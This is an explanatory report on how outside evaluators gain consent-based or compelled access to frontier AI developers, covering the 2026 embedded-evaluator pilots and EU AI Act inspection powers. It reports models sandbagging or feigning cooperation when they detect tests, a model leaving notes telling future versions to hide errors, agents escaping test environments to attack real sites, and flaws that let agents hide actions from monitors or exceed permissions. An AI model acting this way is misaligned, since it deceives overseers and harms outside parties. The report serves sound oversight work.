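# Consent and access rights in the external inspection of frontier AI developers

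## What is external inspection of an AI developer, and where does consent enter?

External inspection of an AI developer is the examination of its models, records, staff or premises by people it does not employ. The developers that matter most are frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. The outside examiners are called evaluators, though some sources call them assessors or auditors. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from the autumn of 2026, cites an estimate of a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Most are nonprofits or consultancies. Governments run a few, called safety institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

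In 2026 one of the nonprofits, METR, asked OpenAI to let it analyse incidents in which AI agents had misbehaved inside the company, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal and works through a long task mostly unattended. Each run leaves a transcript of the instructions, the model's written reasoning, the commands it issued and their results, and an evaluator has to read such transcripts to find out why an agent went wrong. OpenAI agreed to a narrower study. Under the terms it announced on 16 November, METR would study misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) in a single training run, OpenAI's largest to date. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey.

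METR had to accept that answer. The transcripts are on the company's machines, and breaking into those is a crime. The transcripts may also contain customers' data, legal advice or hints about how the company trains its models, which a company has reasons, some of them legal, to keep from outsiders. NPR reported that no law yet required a developer to accept a third-party evaluation. So METR needed consent, meaning a party's permission for an inspection. It lacked an access right, which is an entitlement to see or enter something that the inspected party cannot lawfully refuse.

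Developers have their own reasons to consent to inspection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to account publicly for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can read the sensitive material and report its conclusions to the public. The public then has to trust the evaluator, which is easier if the developer did not dictate what the evaluator saw.

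### Testing a model, auditing a company, monitoring

Most outside inspection so far has meant testing a model. Researchers give it a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. They use some tests to learn what the model can do, for example in hacking or biology, and others to find bad behaviour such as lying. They can often do this from their own offices.

An audit examines the organisation, checking whether its safeguards work, whether its staff follow its safety policy, and whether the evidence it withheld supports its published risk assessment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, is an example. A model can do well on every test even if the company doesn't follow its written safety procedures, and no amount of querying the model would reveal that. One of thezvi's complaints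 about OpenAI's November agreements is that none of the four evaluators will check whether the company follows its own safety practices.

Tests and audits both go out of date. UK AISI has described repeating tests when a model overtakes the previous best, when the developer connects it to new tools, or when outside research gives users new ways to draw out its abilities. Under continuous monitoring, an outsider would also keep watch between tests. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic has pointed to banking as a precedent, where supervisors station resident examiners inside the largest banks to catch risks before they reach the public.

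(The word "monitoring" also has an internal sense, the software with which a developer watches its own agents. In 2026 a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system of this kind and, according to METR, found a number of new vulnerabilities. That was a test of a monitor. No outsider was doing the monitoring.)

### What each level of access can show

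The shallowest level of access is querying a released model, which anyone with an account can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems with evaluating a model this way. The product's safeguards hide how capable the underlying model is, and query limits can keep an evaluator from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result. Any findings also come after the public already has the model.

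An evaluator with access to an unreleased model can find a dangerous capability while the developer can still withhold the model. The developer may also switch off its safety filters for the test, or supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Access to the model's chain of thought, the raw reasoning text it writes before answering, helps evaluators tell whether it cannot do a task or is declining to do it. But evaluators can sample answers to only a small fraction of the inputs a model might meet, and they rarely have much time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, publicly reported having four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary.

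Models have also learned to recognise tests. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that deliberately underperform, or act more cooperative than they are, when they detect one. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, an evaluator specialising in AI deception, gives an idea of the size of the effect from a project with OpenAI on the older model o3. When the researchers removed passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo asks developers for deeper access, so it has an interest in the conclusion it draws. Still, the experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary query access does not allow.

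The next kind of access is to the model's weights and internals. Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model behaves, and activations are the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. An evaluator who sees the probability the model assigns to each possible next word can estimate its abilities more precisely from fewer samples. One who can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen data) can bring out behaviour that safety training has suppressed. Activations may also reveal things that the model's text leaves out. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview, in which the model wrote that it suspected a test at a rate of 0.8%, while probes of its activations found unspoken suspicion at a rate of 6.5%.

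This level of access creates a security risk. An evaluator may be able to work out the model's size and architecture from those probabilities, and even the weights from still deeper access. The weights are what a competitor or a spy would most want. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain much of the risk by having evaluators run their tools through an interface, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers.

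An evaluator can study a model's internals to learn about its current state, and its training data and records to learn how it reached that state and what it has done since. Training data can show which dangerous subjects the model has had the chance to learn. Records of training runs, with the model's reasoning and the rewards it earned, can show whether training encouraged the behaviour in question. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions an example that OpenAI published, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from the user. A test of the finished model could easily have missed that. But records contain only what software logged, and METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up the evidence of their misbehaviour. Records also don't make up for shallow access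 to the model. Charnock and colleagues point to backdoors, hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour, which are very hard to detect through queries even with the full training dataset.

Inspectors can learn why a company judged a risk acceptable only from its documents and staff. For its reviews of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR notes that its 2025 review of an earlier report also drew on interviews with key employees. Such answers are harder to check than a log. OpenAI once assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, but METR could not check this without seeing those results.

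The last step is to place an evaluator on site. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months and can follow up a remark or a puzzling file immediately instead of sending a written question. The fullest form is employee-level access, comparable to what the developer's own staff have for similar work. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six people from METR have roughly this access at Anthropic, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. On-site evaluators do not always have employee-level access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the nonprofit's staff will work on site but that their access is not comparable to an employee's.

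### Entry, conduct and publication

A developer can consent to some parts of an inspection and not others. Consent to entry covers who may come in and what they may access. Consent to conduct covers which tests inspectors may run, which files they may copy and which employees they may question. Consent to publication covers what they may disclose to others.

The Transluce agreement shows that an inspector's freedom can differ between entry, conduct and publication. OpenAI approves each member of the team beforehand. Transluce may use some of its own tests on the models available to it, but OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access it requests. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI may ask it to redact other non-public information. A developer that wants help fixing a model gets most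 of the benefit from the inspection itself, but the public learns nothing until somebody publishes the results.

Consent is informed when the party giving it knows what the inspector will do and what could go wrong. After two outside tests of its models went wrong in July 2026, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with testers and how it assesses their requests to lower safeguards or switch on internet access. It had evidently left some of these terms vague when it gave consent earlier.

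Bounds are the limits written into the permission, such as named models, dates and materials. They protect secrets but can also steer an inspector away from problems, so the permitted grounds for refusal matter a great deal. UA.News reports that OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets the company withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but that OpenAI has promised not to withhold information merely because it is unflattering. Arms control treaties use a stricter arrangement called managed access, which lets the inspected party shield named secrets but still obliges it to help resolve the inspector's question.

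Consent is revocable if the developer can withdraw it. Charnock and colleagues mention temporary accounts that expire automatically, and a developer could close one early. An evaluator would still remember what she had read, so revocation mainly affects further entry, further tests and anything still unpublished. A developer can agree to limit this power. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's publications and can only require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, though it could presumably still end METR's access.

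### Invitation, condition, compulsion

Outsiders can gain access to an AI developer in three ways, most commonly by invitation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the two government institutes. Under such an arrangement, the company does not have to invite even a government body back. Private evaluators are more strongly affected by this dependence on invitations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

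Second, a developer may accept inspection as a condition of getting a licence, entering a market or winning a contract. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a mild case. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories undertake to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, including at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The Code leaves "appropriate" vague, and Charnock and colleagues propose a scale on which queries with minimal information would count as "best practice", while "the state of the art" would require some access to internals. Apollo Research suggests that governments set a firmer condition by writing evaluation standards into their procurement of AI for high-stakes uses.

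A compelled inspection does not need the developer's consent, because the law allows it and penalises refusal. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general alleges 80 incidents involving a "loss of control". In an American civil suit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. The state's lawyers may therefore obtain the kind of agent records that METR could only ask for, possibly under a court order that keeps the records from the public.

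### The incidents of 2026

A run of incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test broke into outside organisations, made all this urgent. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and METR was among those who later investigated. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed two further cases. In a hacking exercise at UK AISI, models went beyond the simulated networks they were allowed to attack. UK AISI counted 19 such events. Two were by GPT-5.6 Sol, whose actions included reusing an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed, and the rest were by that other developer's models. At Irregular, a security testing firm, a misconfigured environment gave a model access to the internet, where it exploited a real website whose address matched the name of its fictional target. Irregular reported related incidents with other developers'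 models too. The UK AISI and Irregular cases happened in the evaluators' own test environments, with safeguards deliberately lowered, so they are both evidence of what the models will do and a reason for care in how outsiders test them.

Political pressure followed at the end of September, when executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary. Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named its first embedded assessors as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that studies model internals.

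## What access have developers agreed to so far?

The US government's access to unreleased frontier models began with an offer from OpenAI. In the summer of 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next frontier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. That August OpenAI and Anthropic both signed agreements with the institute, which has since become CAISI, covering major new models before and after their release. The institute had no power to enforce its early access. Altman's announcement also renewed a pledge to spend at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources on safety, which Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had left the company, had said OpenAI was not keeping.

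A year later OpenAI described how CAISI had used the access. CAISI had tested models for dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and in July 2025 it began testing ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI's specialists used early access to learn how the system was built and later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws, but at first thought that the product's other protections made both useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker slips the agent his own instructions, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

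OpenAI chose this example, and it comes from a field where the company and the tester want the same thing, since OpenAI could fix the flaws before a criminal found them. The example is weaker evidence of how a voluntary agreement works when a finding would delay a release.

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements with CAISI, and other developers had signed their own, but access was still voluntary. One of the limits of voluntary testing became clear in April 2026, when UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filters and monitors meant to block dangerous requests. A developer may keep changing safeguards until release, partly in response to what testers find, and a test result holds only for the version tested. Checking whether a patch works means attacking the patched version, which takes more access and time, and the developer controls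 both. UK AISI could only ask for a second look before release, while an institute with an access right could have insisted on one.

### Testing under contract

OpenAI has had private evaluators test its models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, before either institute existed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the access they received. For GPT-5, evaluators had secure access to early versions of the model and to some of OpenAI's own test results. Those testing its hacking and biology skills used the model with and without its safeguards, and several organisations could read its chain of thought.

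Other outsiders reviewed OpenAI's methods. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, its staff fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Because few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, OpenAI spent several weeks showing reviewers its methods and results and collecting their recommendations. It adopted some and published its reasons for declining the rest. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it also asked a panel of experts to test their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how useful the answers were.

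Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require evaluators to get its written approval before they publish anything. They also treat whatever an evaluator produces with an unreleased model as confidential, and a model counts as unreleased if it is not publicly available on the proposed publication date. A finding about a model that OpenAI used only internally could therefore stay secret long after the test. This secrecy mattered less when the main worry was what customers might do with a product. By early 2026, developers were using their most capable models as agents in their own research, sometimes for months before release, so an evaluator who tested only upcoming products could miss the systems that posed the most immediate risk.

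### Four companies in one assessment

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment" and whether it could survive the companies' security and monitoring. A rogue deployment is a set of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

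The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR also used its own tests of public models, published documents, and the results of an exercise that an Anthropic employee had started separately, in which an outsider attacked Anthropic's defences from inside the company. METR concluded that the AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to stop.

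METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the report and could not control its conclusions. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which METR had needed a company's approval for some of its reports.

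A company could also withdraw from METR's pilot for any reason until it had approved the release of its information, and METR had agreed not to disclose the withdrawal. All four participants could have withdrawn after seeing METR's assessment of them but stayed, so the report covers companies that were willing to accept its findings. Readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and left. METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and it tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026.

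### Outsiders on the premises

Evaluators could do all of this without working in a developer's office. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outsiders into its office for two pieces of work.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and Redwood Research attack its monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to internal code and documentation and to some of the technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

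They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get around its security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The company said that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. The same problem arose with GPT-5.5, though these evaluators had far deeper access than UK AISI usually gets. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system while they attacked it, so their findings apply to the system as it stood on 21 July.

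The investigation of the Hugging Face breach was much shorter. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two people from METR and one from another nonprofit initially had two days on site. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which their own report described as having significantly worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

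The two jobs were different, and demonstrating a software flaw is easier than reconstructing what many agents did and why. Still, the comparison suggests that time on site can matter as much as which files an evaluator may open. An evaluator with six days to review a very large set of transcripts must either read a sample or rely on automated review.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, saying the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published at the end of the month, interpreted the companies' promises as employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. It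 also warned that the promises might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on what the companies did.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) describes embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and uses it, and talk to employees directly. Anthropic says this access lets them verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments, which is a form of audit.

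The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will test and attack models, assess their alignment and try out their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic wrote that many details were still being worked out and gave no start date for Faculty's staff. The deal is not exclusive for either company. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, Accenture will do similar work for other developers, and Anthropic promised to name more evaluators within weeks.

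The choice of Accenture did not satisfy everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter the same day asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", which they took to exclude evaluators with other significant business with the developers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but did not want a handful of organisations to control the oversight. Anthropic was already in talks with METR, which would cover its own costs. Those talks led to the employee-like access that Anthropic announced on 15 October.

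Within five weeks of Amodei's essay, Anthropic had given one evaluator something close to what he had promised, under published terms. Anthropic does not appear to have published comparable terms for Faculty by late November. Until it does, outsiders cannot compare the Faculty arrangement, which is larger and better funded, with the other one.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, commits them to less than the two chief executives had promised. Its pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator does not specify a level of access or length of stay. A company could satisfy it by hiring one firm to examine its safeguards from the firm's own offices.

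When OpenAI announced its embedded assessments in November, it said they supported its commitments under the Accord, which it summarised as agreeing to "independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted by ITPro. thezvi thinks it plausible that the pilots meet the Accord. But OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September, and he reads this as a retreat from the stronger promise to the weaker one. He may be right, but a company has obvious reasons to cite a document it signed at the White House. Leaving out the pledge is thin evidence of a decision to abandon it, and the terms of the pilots are better evidence.

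### OpenAI's four pilots

Apollo Research has the largest team whose size is public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that its developers use to align or control it or its successors. OpenAI has put the job in the form of four claims for Apollo to test:

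- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong evaluations and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while the company used them internally.
- If a model did reason its way towards subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

This follows the design that Apollo proposed in September, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. An advantage of this method is that OpenAI must commit to claims that could turn out to be false. But the claims differ in how well the evidence can support them. One clear case from the company's records would refute the third claim, but harmless transcripts can't prove it, however many there are, because the software may have missed one that would refute the claim. The fourth claim is a prediction about reasoning that perhaps nobody has seen yet. Apollo can test it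 by provoking such reasoning and checking whether the monitors detect it, but only for the kinds of reasoning it manages to provoke.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo selected models, both released and unreleased, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Apollo will also get relevant training data and test results, records of OpenAI's changes to the training, and the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. OpenAI will supply computing power and researchers who can explain what the material means. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, and it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

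METR's pilot gives deeper access but covers only one training run. The run uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. METR can sample the relevant checkpoints, read the model's attempts at tasks, and see what OpenAI's monitors recorded about misbehaviour during the run. Within the run, METR sets its own priorities. It can search the records, form a suspicion and then design an experiment to draw out the behaviour, as an employee might. Its task includes looking for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, which it could not find by reviewing OpenAI's test results alone.

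METR's findings there will not show how OpenAI's agents behave when staff use them elsewhere in the company. OpenAI and METR have also "preliminarily agreed" on a second, broader look at the monitoring system, but they have not settled its scope. OpenAI describes the first phase as subject to "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements", and Mother Jones points out that the company does not say what these are.

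Transluce has the shortest pilot, six weeks starting in early December. After initial training, OpenAI trains its models further to make them useful and safe, then runs evaluations to check whether they are aligned. Transluce will examine whether those evaluations are good enough to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a trick instead of doing the task. OpenAI will give Transluce access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their raw chains of thought. It will also share a selection of non-public evaluations, a large number of transcripts from past training and test runs, and the documents in which it argues that its systems are safe.

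This is sensible to check early, because OpenAI's assurances about its models depend on those evaluations, and a model can pass a bad test. The question of what OpenAI does with the results is left for a second assessment of about eight weeks, which OpenAI and Transluce say they intend to carry out in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, but they have not finalised the details. If the two disagree about access in the meantime, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report without redactions. Both are above the managers Transluce deals with, but still inside the OpenAI organisation.

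Goodfire's pilot is the hardest to classify. Its researchers will use the firm's own software to study model internals during training, helping OpenAI to spot problems, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The work may well make the models safer, but helping a company repair its models is different from telling the public whether the company's claims are true. Counting Goodfire as a fourth inspector without noting that difference would be misleading.

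### Employee-level access, or something less?

OpenAI says assessors in the pilots receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". The main dispute about the announcement became whether "some" is enough to honour Altman's pledge.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the critics' case in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that the four assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. This fits OpenAI's descriptions, which promise Apollo and Transluce access to researchers who can provide context but do not mention such researchers for METR or Goodfire. She also objected that nobody has access to the company's internal Slack, where employees message one another. New employees learn much about a company from reading such messages,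 including which problems worry people and which warnings managers brushed aside, whereas an evaluator who can only request documents has to know beforehand that they exist.

Some of the sharpest criticism of OpenAI's November terms came from three safety researchers it had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration on safety. All three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, and they regard the terms as a step back from Altman's pledge, according to thezvi. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. He said he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening, given what Altman had promised in public, and nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance against the company, but they had also seen how it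 deals with outside investigators, and Balesni's account agrees with what the evaluators have published about their terms.

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI gave each assessor different terms, with very different amounts of time and access. (Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) The variation proves little by itself, because different questions call for different materials. But readers of the assessments will have to work out what each evaluator was able to see.

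OpenAI answered that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, those that matter most for assessing the key safety claims. She is right that the access is deep. Few outsiders had ever seen checkpoints, training records or raw reasoning from unreleased models, and two years earlier OpenAI had been offering the US government an early look at a finished model. The company also has reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who reads Slack for four months would learn a good deal of proprietary information, and Reuters has reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking such information to their rivals.

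The lack of standards explains why the terms of access vary and why everyone had to negotiate them from scratch, but not why OpenAI's terms fell so far below what Altman had promised. Anthropic wrote in September that there were as yet no standards for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. But Altman had pledged "employee-like" access, which is itself a measure. METR described it more exactly in October, saying that an evaluator would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Anthropic managed to give METR roughly that, under the same absence of standards. If OpenAI thinks this access is too dangerous to give to outsiders, or needs more time to arrange, it could say so.

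GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a detailed proposal, came out nine days after the pledges. It recommends that developers begin hosting assessments immediately and that these cover at least three subjects: how developers monitor their internal agents, which security controls and permissions limit those agents, and whether the models are aligned. It also recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate problems.

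OpenAI's pilots cover alignment well, since most of the work by Apollo, METR and Transluce is about it. They cover monitoring in part, through Apollo's fourth claim and METR's records of one run, and would cover more of it if OpenAI and METR agree on the second assessment. None of the four pilots appears to focus mainly on the agents' security controls and permissions, even though the researchers from METR and Redwood had found a possible hole in Codex's permissions in the summer. Apollo's two reports in four months would roughly match the quarterly schedule, if they appear on time. The pilots lack continuity, since Apollo's and Transluce's have end dates and the first phase of METR's is tied to one training run.

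Although thezvi is sure that the pilots fall short of the pledge, he is glad that OpenAI is hosting them voluntarily and with credible partners. He hopes they lead to something better. The plans for early 2027 make this possible, but the published terms give evaluators no right to the next stage. OpenAI will decide whether to continue after it sees the first stage's findings.

### First results

By late November there was little evidence for judging the embedded arrangements. Transluce had not started, and even if it begins on time, its six weeks will last until mid-January 2027. Apollo's four months will last until at least mid-March.

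Anthropic's arrangement is further along. On 5 November, three weeks after the company announced METR's access, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. Anthropic had been publishing its own figures on the subject for months, but this assessment came from an outside organisation. NPR reports that the finding of a significant speed-up alarmed people in the field, because it bears on how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. Some of these people called for new regulation of the practice.

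## When can a government inspect without the developer's consent?

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and OpenAI can decline to renew any of its pilots. A government can sometimes inspect a developer without its consent. How much the government learns depends on who may inspect what, who chooses the inspector, and what the developer would lose by refusing. The EU's AI Act gives officials extensive power to examine a model. In the United States, state laws mostly require developers to write reports, and officials usually have to open an investigation or sue to get the records behind them.

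### The EU AI Act

The AI Act gives its inspection powers to the European Commission, the EU's executive. They apply to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office carries out most of this inspection work. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce.

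The Commission will usually start by requesting documents. Article 91, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), lets it request the documents that the Act obliges a developer to keep, such as its account of how it trained and tested the model, and any further information needed to judge whether the developer is complying. Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. A panel of independent scientists that advises the office can also ask the Commission to send a request.

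The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a formal request or answers it with incorrect or misleading information. It therefore has more reason to trust a developer's answers than a private evaluator does. METR, for example, once had to take OpenAI's word about its internal results and could not have fined the company for a false answer.

If the paperwork is not enough to judge compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel, to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access to source code and access through an API, the interface that other software uses to query a model. According to Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations*, a request must state its legal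 basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for failing to give access.

Studying what happens inside a model takes more than an API and source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission's procedural rules in force since 10 August, lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is working. The last of these should allow experiments like Apollo's on o3, in which researchers edited the model's reasoning. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. So, at least for the model it is evaluating, it can order roughly what Altman promised in September, which OpenAI's critics say he did not deliver.

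The rules also cover some ways a developer could obstruct an evaluation while appearing to cooperate. The Commission can set minimum technical requirements, including how quickly the model must respond and how many queries the connection must handle. It can also order the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. With such logs, a company could work out what the evaluators suspected, or train the model to do well on their questions. Private evaluators rarely have this protection, and the ones who attacked OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer had to work on the company's own devices.

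The Commission chooses the inspectors, who may be its own staff or independent experts. It can recruit experts from the scientific panel, from a standing list drawn up after an open call, or through ordinary procurement. The developer may object to an expert in writing but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss an expert if the objection clearly proves that she does not meet the Act's criteria, if a change of circumstances puts her independence in serious doubt, or if she fails to protect confidential information.

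When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against some of the people who know the subject best, since METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have current arrangements with developers. The Commission could still appoint them, because the rules only require it to take such ties into account.

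### What refusing the Commission costs

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million.

Before imposing such a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can see the evidence against it, although some confidential documents go only to its outside lawyers and experts. If fined, it can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. A request for access restarts that period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years.

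Under Article 93, the Commission can also request that a developer comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an urgent case, where the Commission sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, it can keep the model off the EU market before opening proceedings. A developer's refusal to give access would not meet those conditions by itself.

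These powers are weaker than physical compulsion, since the Commission cannot enter a data centre in Texas and copy a model's weights. A developer could refuse inspection and pay the fine, or leave the European market, though leaving would not necessarily cancel a fine for an earlier refusal. For an American company, the AI Act therefore works partly by making inspection a condition of access to the EU market.

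The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission has no right to examine its most capable internal model, which may be the one running as an agent in the developer's own research. Articles 91 and 92 cover information and models but do not mention entering offices or questioning employees in person, both of which the Commission can do in competition cases.

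The public may also learn little from a compelled evaluation. The experts must keep sensitive information confidential, and the Commission generally cannot disclose business secrets obtained for its proceedings. An ordinary reader might learn more from METR's report on four companies, which depended entirely on the companies' consent.

Once the Commission decides to evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act and appoints outside experts, the developer cannot lawfully refuse them access. The Act does not oblige the Commission to evaluate any model, however, so NPR was right about routine testing when it reported in the autumn that no law required developers to accept a third-party evaluation.

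### The Code of Practice

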